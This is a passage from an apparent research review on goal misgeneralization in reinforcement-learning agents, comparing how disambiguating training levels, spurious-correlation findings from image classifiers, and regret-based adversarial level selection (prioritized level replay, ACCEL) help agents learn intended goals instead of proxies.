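Similarly, a mouse that trains on ordinary mazes first may value the corner so much that it has little left to learn about the cheese. This suggests including disambiguating mazes from the start instead of adding them once the mouse can navigate. A comment on *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about which goals agents learn by default, also suggests that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than which final solution is simplest.

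The evidence for this is indirect because Brown and Young did not vary α. They also trained each agent with only one seed and used one network design and one algorithm.

Their second stage also did not penalize the agent's old goal, whereas a disambiguating maze penalizes the mouse for going to the corner. An agent that had learned to seek red objects could keep doing so in the second stage and still reach every red cross. In the model, training with an unrewarded object in the maze lowers the value of that object's features, so late disambiguating levels might undo a proxy more easily than the two-stage results imply.

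Disambiguating levels early in training would not guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. The agents that Elliott and colleagues trained sought the corner first, even though they had plenty of these levels from the start. An unskilled mouse may also reach displaced cheese too rarely to learn much from it.

A direct test would train three groups of agents on the same number of disambiguating mazes. The first group would see them in the first tenth of training, the second in the last tenth, and the third at even intervals throughout. If goals learned early interfere with learning the intended goal, the second group should do worst.

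### Keys as a more frequent signal

The third possible advantage of a proxy is density. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines *reward density* as the share of an environment's possible transitions (moves between states) that earn more than the baseline reward. Rewards are *sparse* when this share is above zero but very small.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent collected too many keys in Keys and Chests partly because rewards for keys would be denser than rewards for chests. Opening a chest uses up a key, so key pickups come sooner than chest openings and happen at least as often. In the version with 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open at most three chests, but a goal that rewarded both keys and chests would give reward up to six times in the same level.

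However, whether the proxy is denser depends on how one specifies it. If it rewards only keys, the mouse can collect three rewards, the same number as under the intended goal. Once the mouse holds a key, ten squares contain a chest it could open, while only two still contain a key. By the formal definition, chests could even be the denser goal in these levels.

The mouse never receives any reward for keys, but PPO gives density another way to influence training. The network learns to estimate future reward as well as to choose actions, and PPO strengthens actions that turn out better than estimated. When chests are everywhere, picking up a key should raise the estimate and so reinforce the pickup before the mouse reaches a chest. In a level with ten keys and three chests, a fourth key is worthless, but if keys were always useful in training, the network may still assign value to it. This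 explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

The abundance of chests could also explain the high α this game needed, without appealing to density. With ten chests in the maze, a mouse on its way to the next key will often run into one, so it hardly needs to look for them. Seeking keys therefore earns nearly as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. Detours for spare keys also lose little reward, as the earlier calculation showed.

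The shields in Monster Gridworld are a similar proxy, but the grid starts with equal numbers of shields and apples. So a useful but unrewarded object can become a proxy even if it isn't more common than the rewarded one.

To isolate the effect of density, researchers could make each chest require two or three keys, so that the mouse would pick up more keys for every reward. They would need to adjust the layouts so that collecting spare keys took the same effort as before. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* argues that sparsity alone doesn't reliably indicate how hard a task is, which is another reason for caution.

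### Salience, simplicity and density

A proxy can be simple without being salient or dense. "Go right" is a simple goal in CoinRun, even though nothing on the screen draws attention to it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that agents tend to adopt the simplest goal that succeeds in training, because a simple goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, which makes training more likely to find it. The post reports no experiments, but the complexity measurements by Elliott and colleagues fit the conjecture.

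But simplicity doesn't predict which games need the most disambiguating data. Training removed the CoinRun proxy at a lower α than the corner proxy, even though going right seems simpler than finding the way to a corner through a maze and so should have been harder to remove. Simplicity may still have an effect, since the games differ in many other ways, but it can't be the only factor.

| Property of the proxy | Example | Have researchers varied it on its own? |
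|---|---|---|
| Salience | A dish shown in six channels | Yes, in Cheese on a Dish |
| Simplicity | "Go right" in CoinRun | No |
| Density | Keys in Keys and Chests | No |

The dish experiment separates the three unusually well. Reaching the dish and reaching the cheese are equally complex tasks, and each would be rewarded once per episode, with or without the extra channels. Only the sum of the copied weights matters, so the copies also leave the same amount of slack in the network's parameters whichever object it learns to follow. The extra channels instead change how fast the network learns.

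Work on image classifiers has gone further in separating these factors. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, or how well it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, which is close to what salience means here. It varies both and finds that nonlinear networks were more prone to shortcuts than linear ones, and that depth strengthened this bias. If the same holds for agents, a deeper network might need a higher α on the same set of mazes.

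The two factors may not be fully independent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a misleading feature's measured availability rose as its correlation with the correct label increased. Raising α weakens the correlation between proxy and reward, so disambiguating levels might both penalize the proxy and make it less salient. The second effect would be largest for a proxy that is salient mainly because it has always matched the reward. It would be smaller for one like the six-channel dish, which keeps its advantage however often it misleads the mouse.

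## What do minority groups in supervised learning show?

Image classifiers can make much the same mistake as the mouse. They learn by *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, or label. If an irrelevant feature matches the label in most examples, which researchers call a *spurious correlation*, a classifier may rely on that feature. Experiments on classifiers have varied some things that the agent experiments kept fixed, including network size and the proportion of exceptions in the training data (separately from their number).

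### Birds on the wrong background

A standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and most landbirds in front of a forest, but about one bird in twenty has the wrong background. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

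| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The *minority groups* are the two in which the background points to the wrong label. Together they have 240 images, or 5% of the total.

After standard training, a ResNet50 (a widely used image network) classified 97.3% of test images correctly, but its *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups, was only 60.0%. The average stays high because the smallest group, waterbirds on land, is so small that getting 40% of it wrong lowers average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

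The parts of this problem correspond roughly to those of Cheese in the Corner:

| Waterbirds | Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|
| Image | Level |
| Bird | Cheese |
| Background | Corner |
| Label | Reward |
| Image with a misleading background | Disambiguating level |
| Minority share (5%) | Disambiguating fraction, α |
| Worst-group accuracy | Return on disambiguating levels |

### Ignoring the exceptions or memorizing them

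A network can do badly on a minority group because it never learned those training images, or because it memorized them without learning anything that applies to new ones. Sagawa and colleagues produced both failures on Waterbirds by changing how tightly the network could fit its training data:

| Training | Average accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images |
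|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 97.6% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped early | 86.2% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The network with standard training got every training image right but failed on 40% of new images in its worst group. The penalized network came within 2.4 points of a perfect average but got nearly two-thirds of its worst group wrong. The same arithmetic underlies the earlier theorem about agents, where training that stops a little short of the best score can produce an agent that fails in rare cases.

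The team then trained networks to minimize the loss on whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. Combined with the weight penalty or early stopping, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to about 85%, compared with 76.9% under standard settings. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the person is blond, the spurious feature is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 images. Under standard settings, the new objective made no difference on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. A network that has already memorized the blond men has almost no training loss left to reduce on them, so giving them more weight changes little.

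### Why a larger network can do worse

If memorization is the problem, a network with more room to memorize might do worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, where overparameterization means making a model larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. They weighted the images so that all four groups counted equally in training. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counted as much as about 62 landbirds on land.

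Among networks of different widths trained on CelebA, the narrowest reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while those wide enough to fit all the training images fell below 40%. The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model, which classified random combinations of features from a network already trained on other images. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations, and models large enough to fit every training image reached 57.6% at best. Average accuracy rose with size on both datasets, so a designer who looked only at the average would have picked the larger models.

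The harm from increasing model size depended on the weighting. Without weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, below 50% on CelebA and around 56% on Waterbirds. Large models therefore lose the benefit of weighting, but small models trained without it may still rely on the spurious feature.

### Counting what has to be memorized

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) used artificial data to find out what drives the effect. Each of 3,000 examples had 100 *core* numbers, which depended on the label, and 100 *spurious* numbers, which depended on a second attribute that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The core numbers were much noisier than the spurious ones. Small models again did best, with a worst-group accuracy of 71.5%, while large models levelled off at about 45%.

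The effect depended on two properties of the data. Large models did worse as the majority share rose, but when the groups were equal in size, they outperformed smaller ones. Large models also did worse as the spurious numbers became less noisy relative to the core ones. Replacing the spurious numbers with pure noise stopped size from being harmful.

Their explanation is that a large model fits every training example one way or another, and training favours solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. With the settings above, the count goes roughly like this:

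1. A model that relies on the spurious numbers is right about nearly all of the 2,700 majority examples. It has to memorize the 300 minority examples.
2. A model that relies on the core numbers does equally well in every group, but noise makes those numbers point to the wrong label about 16% of the time. It has to memorize about 480 examples, spread across all the groups.
3. Memorizing 300 is cheaper than memorizing 480, so training settles on the spurious numbers.
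4. If half of the examples were in the minority, the first model would have to memorize 1,500 and the second still only about 480. Training would then settle on the core numbers.

By this count, the switch comes at a minority share of about 16%, the error rate of the core numbers. This is approximate, since a model also has to do some memorizing for examples that it gets right by too small a margin. The switch depends here on the share of exceptions rather than the size of the dataset, because doubling the dataset doubles both amounts of memorization and doesn't change which option needs less.

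The paper proves a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features. Because there are so many noise features, each example's noise is almost unrelated to every other example's. The classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on that example's own noise, which barely affects its other predictions. Each memorized example adds to the squared size of the weights, ‖*w*‖², and training picks the smallest weights that fit all the data. With *n* training examples, of which *n*_min are in the minority, the sizes satisfy

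$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min}, \qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,n,$$

where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive and do not depend on the size of the dataset. When *n*_min is a small enough fraction of *n*, relying on the spurious feature needs smaller weights.

The theorem covers minority shares of up to one in 2,001. If the spurious feature is also much less noisy than the core one, a large enough classifier correctly classifies at most a third of its worst group, which is worse than guessing. Without noise features to use for memorization, a classifier trained on weighted data can correctly classify more than three-quarters of its worst group at the same minority share.

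The same argument explains why weighting fails. Once a large classifier can fit every example, training leads to the same solution whatever the weights are.

Sagawa and colleagues point out that their artificial data is based on the assumption that the network relies on the spurious feature because that feature is less noisy. In practice, a network might rely on the spurious feature because the core feature is more complicated.

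### Throwing away majority images

If the share of exceptions decides which feature is cheaper, removing majority examples should help even though it adds no information. The 2020 study tried this by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that left 224 of the 4,795 images. On CelebA it left 3.4% of the data:

| Training on CelebA | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
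|---|---|---|
| Large network, all images, no weighting | 95.4% | Below 50% |
| Small network, all images, weighted | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Large network, 3.4% of images, equal groups | 88.9% | 84.9% |

The large network trained on groups of equal size did best on its worst group, although its training data included no more blond men than the others' did. Its average accuracy was about six points lower than with ordinary training on all the data.

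Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, choose which images to keep without knowing each image's group. They train two networks. The first gives extra weight to images that are already easy for it to classify, which pushes it towards the spurious feature. The second trains with the first one's predictions added to its own, so it has to learn what the first did not. An image's average loss over training estimates how much a network has to memorize it, and takes little compute to calculate. The method uses this loss to give each image one difficulty score for the background and another for the bird. It first keeps images with difficult backgrounds, which are mostly from minority groups, and fills the remaining places using the bird scores.

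They then trained ordinary networks on different selections from Waterbirds, balancing the two bird classes but not the backgrounds. The results average three runs:

| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98.0% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 96.7% | 62.2% |
| 10% chosen by the method | 92.8% | 91.9% |
| Random 10%, balanced using group labels | 93.7% | 92.7% |

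These results show that both the number and the share of exceptions matter, which the maze experiments could not settle. A random 10% of the images has about the same minority share as the full set but only around 24 minority images instead of 240. Training on it lowered worst-group accuracy by 19 points but hardly changed average accuracy. Choosing the images raised the minority share without adding minority images, and worst-group accuracy rose by nearly 11 points. Most of that improvement seems to have come from balance, since a random selection with equal groups (last row) did at least as well as the more elaborate method.

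The contrast was greater on a dataset of coloured digits where only 0.5% of examples were in the minority. Worst-group accuracy was 57% after training on all the data, 2% after training on a random tenth and 83% after training on the chosen tenth.

Removing data after a network has learned from it may be less effective. In a 2022 experiment in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, networks learned a spurious pattern from a few training examples. The researchers deleted those examples and continued training on the rest, but on all three datasets the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before. The remaining data did not penalize the pattern, so training on it put little pressure on the networks to drop it. Balanced groups do penalize reliance on the background, because the background predicts the correct label only half the time.

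### Which feature comes first?

The memorization argument is about which solution a network ends up with, while *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) is about the order in which a network learns. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

They analyse a two-layer network on data where each example is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise. Early in training, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's influence on the output grows steadily. The core feature's influence grows at a rate proportional to its squared magnitude, ‖*v*_c‖², times the share of examples in its class. The spurious feature's influence grows at a rate proportional to ‖*v*_s‖² times the difference between how often it appears with the right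 class and with the wrong one, which is large when the majority group is large.

Suppose there are two classes of equal size, each with a minority share of α. The spurious feature then grows faster when

$$\|v_s\|^2\,(1-2\alpha) > \|v_c\|^2.$$

Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition of the same form for a related model. At an α of 1%, the network learns the spurious feature first if it is just 1.02 times as strong as the core feature, measured by squared magnitude. At 10% it has to be 1.25 times as strong, and at 25% twice as strong. Raising α from near zero to 10% therefore reduces the spurious feature's early influence on training by only a fifth. If the background is much easier to learn than the bird, the network will still learn the background first despite a modest number of exceptions.

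Yang and colleagues also show how an early lead can last. They measure how noisy a feature is by its noise-to-signal ratio, *R*, which is its variation divided by its magnitude. Somewhat later in training, if the minority groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about

$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c}$$

to the output on majority examples, where the correct outputs are +1 and −1. If the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, this limit is about 0.14. As in *Gradient Starvation*, the easier feature leaves little error from which to learn the other one.

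The early lead appeared in both papers' experiments. On coloured digits, a small network's output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data. On Waterbirds, a ResNet50's response to the background alone grew much faster than its response to the bird alone. However, the theory covers only an early part of training, so it does not predict what share of exceptions would eventually correct the network.

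### The same 2%, with different results

The minority share alone does not determine its effect, because the same share can have very different effects. Delzer and Bender (2026) show this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained networks from scratch on sets of 800 images with a minority share of 2%, or eight images in each of two minority groups.

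| Task | Spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy, training images | Worst-group accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 100% | 1.8% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 100% | 9.2% |
| Is the person blond? | Gender | 100% | 38.2% |

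The network had memorized its minority images in three of the tasks, but in the smiling task it got only one in eight of them right. Delzer and Bender think gender did less damage because it is a complicated feature that a network has to put together from many details of a face. That fits the simplicity-bias account, but the core features also differed between the tasks, and there was only one network for each dataset.

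The 2% that brought a large improvement in CoinRun was about 2,000 exceptions, while these networks had 16. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a small set of exceptions is dangerous than that agents and classifiers differ.

The study also found a limit to balancing. One method retrained the last layer of each network on equal groups, but with eight images per group it had only 32 to train on, and worst-group accuracy on the squares rose only from 1.8% to 4.8%. The method that did best overall generated altered versions of the training images and used a second network to check whether the correct label had changed. Adding the altered images that had misled the original network to the training data raised worst-group accuracy on the squares to 88.3%. The second network stood in for a human expert and was trained on balanced data, so this method had information that the others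 lacked. In a version of the cancer task with a single minority group, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with this method.

Choosing between methods was also difficult because each minority group had only two images in the validation set, the data used to compare settings before the final test. The uncorrected network for the squares scored 97.5% on this set while getting every image in one group wrong. An agent designer who tests on a random sample of levels at a low α would have the same problem.

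### Where the parallel with agents is weaker

The correspondence between minority share and α holds best when both are small. In a task with two labels, a background that matches the wrong label half the time doesn't help the network predict the label. But the corner of a maze can be useful even when the cheese is somewhere else half the time, because the cheese is still far more likely to be there than on any other square. This may be why Elliott and colleagues' agents learned to head for the corner first even when 60% of episodes had randomly placed cheese.

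A label is also more informative than a reward. When a classifier mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the label gives the right answer, and the network can learn from it immediately. A mouse waiting in the corner gets no such correction, so an agent may learn much less than a classifier from the same share of exceptions, at least until the agent reaches the cheese fairly often. Nobody has measured the difference on a matched pair of tasks. Researchers could do so by training one copy of the maze network by reward and another to imitate an expert that always goes to the cheese, then comparing the α each one needs.

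The memorization argument depends on repeated examples and a noisy core feature, but the gridworld mice did not see the same examples repeatedly and were given the exact position of the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have had nothing to memorize, so by this argument training should have favoured the cheese even at a very low α, but the mice learned the proxy. Their failure looks more like that of the penalized and early-stopped networks, which never learned the exceptions. Simplicity bias is a better candidate explanation, along with the difficulty of finding the cheese by accident.

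Sagawa and colleagues found that larger networks did worse when classifiers could fit every training example and were trained with extra weight on minority groups. The standard maze and CoinRun experiments met neither condition, so there is less reason to expect a larger network to do worse in them. An agent trained on a small, fixed set of levels would be a closer match, particularly if its designer repeated the few disambiguating levels. Researchers could test for the effect by varying the size of the network and the number of levels while keeping α fixed.

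Designers probably should not throw away ordinary levels either. The Waterbirds models in the 2020 study could learn the task from 224 images because they started from features another network had already learned. The gridworld agents trained from scratch, and ordinary levels gave them practice that disambiguating levels could not always replace. Where a generator can produce new disambiguating levels, designers can add more of them to raise α and still keep that practice. Weighting failed in the large classifiers because they could memorize their training examples, so extra weight on disambiguating levels is more likely to work when the levels are always new.

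Another difficulty arises when the reward comes from a learned model. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a strong student network that learns from labels produced by a weaker teacher network. They separately vary the minority group's share of the teacher's training data and its share of the images the teacher labels for the student. When the two shares are equal, the student outperforms its teacher, given enough labelled images. When they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear no matter how many images the teacher labels. Something similar could happen if a designer trained a reward model on ordinary mazes and then used it to score an agent in mazes with displaced cheese. Raising α for the agent alone might then achieve less than expected. The theory is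 about labels, so its application to rewards is untested.

### Finding the exceptions

Correcting one spurious feature does not guarantee that a network will stop using others. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, consider training that protects the worst of several known groups but leaves one out. They prove that for at least one choice of the omitted group, though not necessarily every choice, either ordinary training was already as good for the known groups, or some solution that is best for the known groups does worse on the omitted one. Similarly, a maze designer who moves the cheese to break its link with the corner may leave its link with some other landmark intact.

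A designer may be able to find exceptions to a spurious correlation without knowing what the correlation is. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that the images with the highest loss in a trained network were disproportionately from minority groups. They retrained the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss images. On a dataset where the researchers had labelled only one of two spurious features, methods that relied less on those labels were better at reducing dependence on both features.

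Minority examples need not be identified precisely for retraining to help. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as there were real minority examples. Retraining with more weight on the smaller inferred groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although this was a single run on one dataset.

Low reward is a less reliable sign that an agent could do better than high loss is for a classifier. Every bird image has a correct label, but a mouse that earns no reward may be in a maze where no policy could reach the cheese. To apply the same idea to agents, training has to estimate how much better the agent could have done.

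## Can training find and repeat rare disambiguating levels?

A mouse that always runs to the corner has almost no regret in ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, but high regret in most mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. A training process that selects high-regret levels should therefore find disambiguating ones, and it can repeat them far more often than they would come up by chance. This doesn't require identifying the proxy. Once the mouse learns to go to the cheese, its regret in those levels falls, and the process switches to the levels where its regret is now highest.

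This works best when the mouse is already competent. An unskilled mouse has high regret in every maze it could solve, so disambiguating levels don't stand out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this approach, adversarial level selection, with domain randomization in their three gridworlds. They call the process that picks the levels the *adversary*.

### Minimax expected regret

Standard training maximizes average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Under the *minimax expected regret* objective, the adversary chooses the distribution Λ on which the agent's average regret, *G*(π, Λ), is highest. Training then looks for the policy π that keeps this worst case as low as possible:

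$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\,G(\pi,\Lambda).$$

Theorem 2 of the same paper covers any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. After deployment, such a policy earns an average return within ε of the best possible under the intended goal, whatever the values of α and β. The proof takes three steps:

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
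2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's regret there cannot exceed its worst case.

In symbols,

$$G(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\;\le\;\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi,\Lambda)\;\le\;0+\varepsilon.$$

In the earlier example with ε at 0.02, standard training could stop at a mouse that ran to the corner because its average return was close enough to the best. Minimax training would reject that mouse because its regret in disambiguating mazes averages 0.9. It would still accept the mouse that wanders on its way to the cheese, which loses only 0.015 in each maze.

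The theorem assumes an ideal adversary that always finds the level with the highest regret among all possible levels. If the adversary's choice can fall short of the highest regret by up to δ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. This matters little when δ is small, but an adversary that never finds levels with displaced cheese could miss a regret of about 0.9, which would leave the guarantee too weak to be useful.

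The guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. A mouse that has to search for the cheese cannot take the shortest path in every maze, so some regret is unavoidable. If the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.3, reducing regret below 0.3 in mazes where the mouse could do better does not improve the training objective.

### Replaying and editing levels

Real adversaries have to find high-regret levels by trial and error. The simpler of the two that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested is a robust version of prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, developed. It keeps a buffer of up to 4,096 levels and chooses at random between two steps:

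1. *Search.* Generate a batch of new levels, each disambiguating with probability α. The agent plays them without learning from them. Estimate its regret in each level and keep the highest-regret levels in the buffer.
2. *Replay.* Draw a batch of levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret. The agent plays them and learns from them, and the algorithm updates the estimates.

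In these experiments, the algorithm searched twice for every replay, on average. The original algorithm, from *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), draws levels using a mixture of two probabilities,

$$P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)\,P_S + \rho\,P_C,$$

where *P*_S favours levels with high scores and *P*_C favours levels that the agent has not played for a while, whose scores may be out of date. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set ρ to 0.1.

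Jiang and colleagues show that learning from new, random levels can undermine the worst-case guarantee. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a share *p* of training uses levels chosen for high regret, with the rest chosen at random. Once neither the agent nor the adversary can improve by changing strategy alone, the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(1 − *p*) of the best achievable. This gap is at most 0.1 when *p* is 0.95, but when *p* is 0.5 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

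The other algorithm is ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels". It adds a third step after every replay:

3. *Edit.* Make 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just trained on. The agent plays the edited copies without learning from them, and those with high estimated regret go into the buffer.

In the main experiments, each ACCEL edit could add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting point, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could therefore turn one maze with displaced cheese into many similar ones, but could not turn an ordinary maze into a disambiguating one.

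All the methods trained on the same number of game steps, but the adversarial ones used about three times as many steps in total because of the extra scoring. Their training runs in the cheese games took about 80 minutes instead of 40.

### Two ways to estimate regret

The agent's return is easy to measure by letting it play, but calculating regret also requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of filling it in:

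- The *oracle* estimator calculates it exactly. In the cheese games, it finds the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it tries 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect keys and open chests.
- The *sample-based* estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level.

The oracle is available only because these games are simple enough to solve. The researchers included it to stand in for estimators better than those now available for more complex environments.

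The two can disagree badly in disambiguating levels. Take a maze with the cheese ten steps away and γ at 0.99, as in the earlier examples:

| What happens in the maze | Oracle estimate | Sample-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mouse runs to the corner, but once reached the cheese in 30 steps | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Mouse runs to the corner and has never reached the cheese | 0.91 | 0 |
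| Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the sample-based estimator cannot distinguish a mouse with the wrong goal from a mouse in an unsolvable maze, because it detects regret in a level only after the mouse has succeeded there at least once by luck.

### How far the adversaries raised the share

In both cheese games, every adversary selected disambiguating levels more often than they appeared in the underlying distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, both algorithms worked with either estimator at an α of 1%, where domain randomization had failed. Some combinations of algorithm and estimator also worked at lower values of α.

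ACCEL with the oracle did best, largely preventing goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. Prioritized level replay with the sample-based estimator was the least robust adversarial method overall.

At an α of 0.001%, ACCEL's searches would have found only about 16 disambiguating mazes in 200 million training steps. Its edits never moved the cheese, so the mouse would have trained with displaced cheese on at most about 16 different squares, yet it did well when the cheese could be anywhere. This suggests that variety in the cheese's position mattered less than repetition with different walls and starting points, although nobody has tested the two separately.

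The extra game steps probably do not explain the advantage over domain randomization, because at low values of α, domain randomization had not caught up in Cheese on a Dish even with much longer training.

Adversarial selection also reduced the effect of salience. The extra dish channels that had made domain randomization less robust had little effect on the adversarial methods. The adversaries raised the share of disambiguating levels by about the same amount however many channels there were. They can still detect the regret of a mouse that goes to the dish when the cheese is elsewhere, even with extra channels.

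The methods still fell short of the theorem's guarantee. The adversaries selected a smaller share of disambiguating levels as α fell, and most combinations had a threshold below which the agents went back to pursuing the proxy goal. Some agents trained with an adversary also had blind spots. An adversary with a finite buffer can only repeat levels it has found, and when α is 0, search and replay alone find no disambiguating levels.

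### Edits that can move the cheese

To see how much depends on the edits, the team tested four versions of ACCEL. In Cheese in the Corner, they worked as follows:

| Where an edit can put the cheese | Result |
|---|---|
| Leaves it where it is (the main version) | More robust than the next two |
| Moves it every time: to a random square with probability α, otherwise to the corner | Less robust |
| Leaves it alone in about 35% of edited mazes and otherwise follows the previous rule | In between |
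| Moves it to a random square every time | Works even when α is 0 |

The second version did worse because when the adversary found a rare maze with displaced cheese and edited it, the edit nearly always put the cheese back in the corner. Edits that left the cheese where it was let the adversary fill its buffer with variations of that maze.

The last version filled its buffer with disambiguating levels at every α, with either estimator. Its edits supplied the levels that the generator lacked, so α no longer measured how much disambiguating data the agent could get. The result therefore isn't evidence that an adversary can discover a distinction that its tools cannot produce. But a designer might not need to anticipate the proxy to write such an edit. For example, an edit that randomly moved every movable object would also move the cheese.

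### The failure in Keys and Chests

ACCEL with the sample-based estimator did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. With that estimator, the adversaries no longer selected disambiguating levels more often than they came up by chance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of chests. A mouse can easily open three chests by luck in an ordinary level, which has ten. A disambiguating level has only three, so the mouse is much less likely to open them all by luck.

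Suppose a mouse now opens one chest per episode in both kinds of level, where the best possible is three. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2 in both. If its best run opened three chests in the ordinary level but only one in the disambiguating level, the sample-based estimates of regret are 2 and 0, respectively, so the adversary will replay the ordinary level and drop the disambiguating one.

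ACCEL was affected even more than prioritized level replay. The researchers suggest that its greater flexibility hurt it, because it can make many copies of levels that the estimator wrongly scores highly. With the oracle, ACCEL did well in the same game, so the estimator was the main problem.

A more powerful search can make training worse if the regret estimate is biased. This is a serious concern for goal misgeneralization in particular, because the agent has often never done well on the levels where it follows a proxy.

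### Why not choose the levels with the lowest return?

An adversary that chose the levels where the agent gets the lowest return would not have to estimate the best possible return. Choosing levels this way matches the *maximin expected value* objective, under which the best policy is the one with the highest return on the worst levels.

The lowest returns come from levels that no policy can solve. If walls surround the cheese in even one possible maze, every policy has a worst-case return of 0. By this measure, a mouse that runs to the corner or stands still is as good as one that goes to the cheese. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 in an unsolvable maze, where no policy can do better.

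Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried return-minimizing versions of their adversaries in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in the buffer were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes the generator produced. The agents failed even in ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from. These were capability failures as well as failures to learn the intended goal.

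### Better estimators in 2026

An older alternative is to train a second agent and use its return to estimate the best possible return. Jiang and colleagues describe one such algorithm, PAIRED, in which a level generator tries to widen the gap between two agents' returns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest exploring a separate network to estimate the maximum return. But if both PAIRED agents had learned to run to the corner, they would get the same return in a disambiguating maze, and the estimated regret would be zero.

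Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimator called *maximized negative advantage*. It uses the agent's value network, which predicts future return *V*(*s*) from a state *s*. If these predictions were accurate and actions had fixed outcomes, regret would be at least

$$\max_{t}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\right]-V(s_0),$$

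because the best policy could follow the agent's path to its most promising point and then do at least as well as the agent usually does from there. The practical version compares the most promising point in a stretch of play with how things turned out. A level scores highly if the agent often does worse than it seemed about to do.

They tested the estimator in mazes where a small share of random levels required the agent to fetch a key and unlock a door. Ordinary mazes could also contain a key, but the agent could ignore it. In the mazes that required the key, prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with two standard regret estimators and much better with the new one. One of the standard estimators, like the sample-based one, relies on the highest return the agent has achieved in a level, so it tends to miss levels the agent rarely solves.

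The same paper introduces a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it. Combined with the new estimator, the generator outperformed the other methods in the key mazes, and its advantage grew as the training mazes got larger. Training took about four times as long as with the replay methods.

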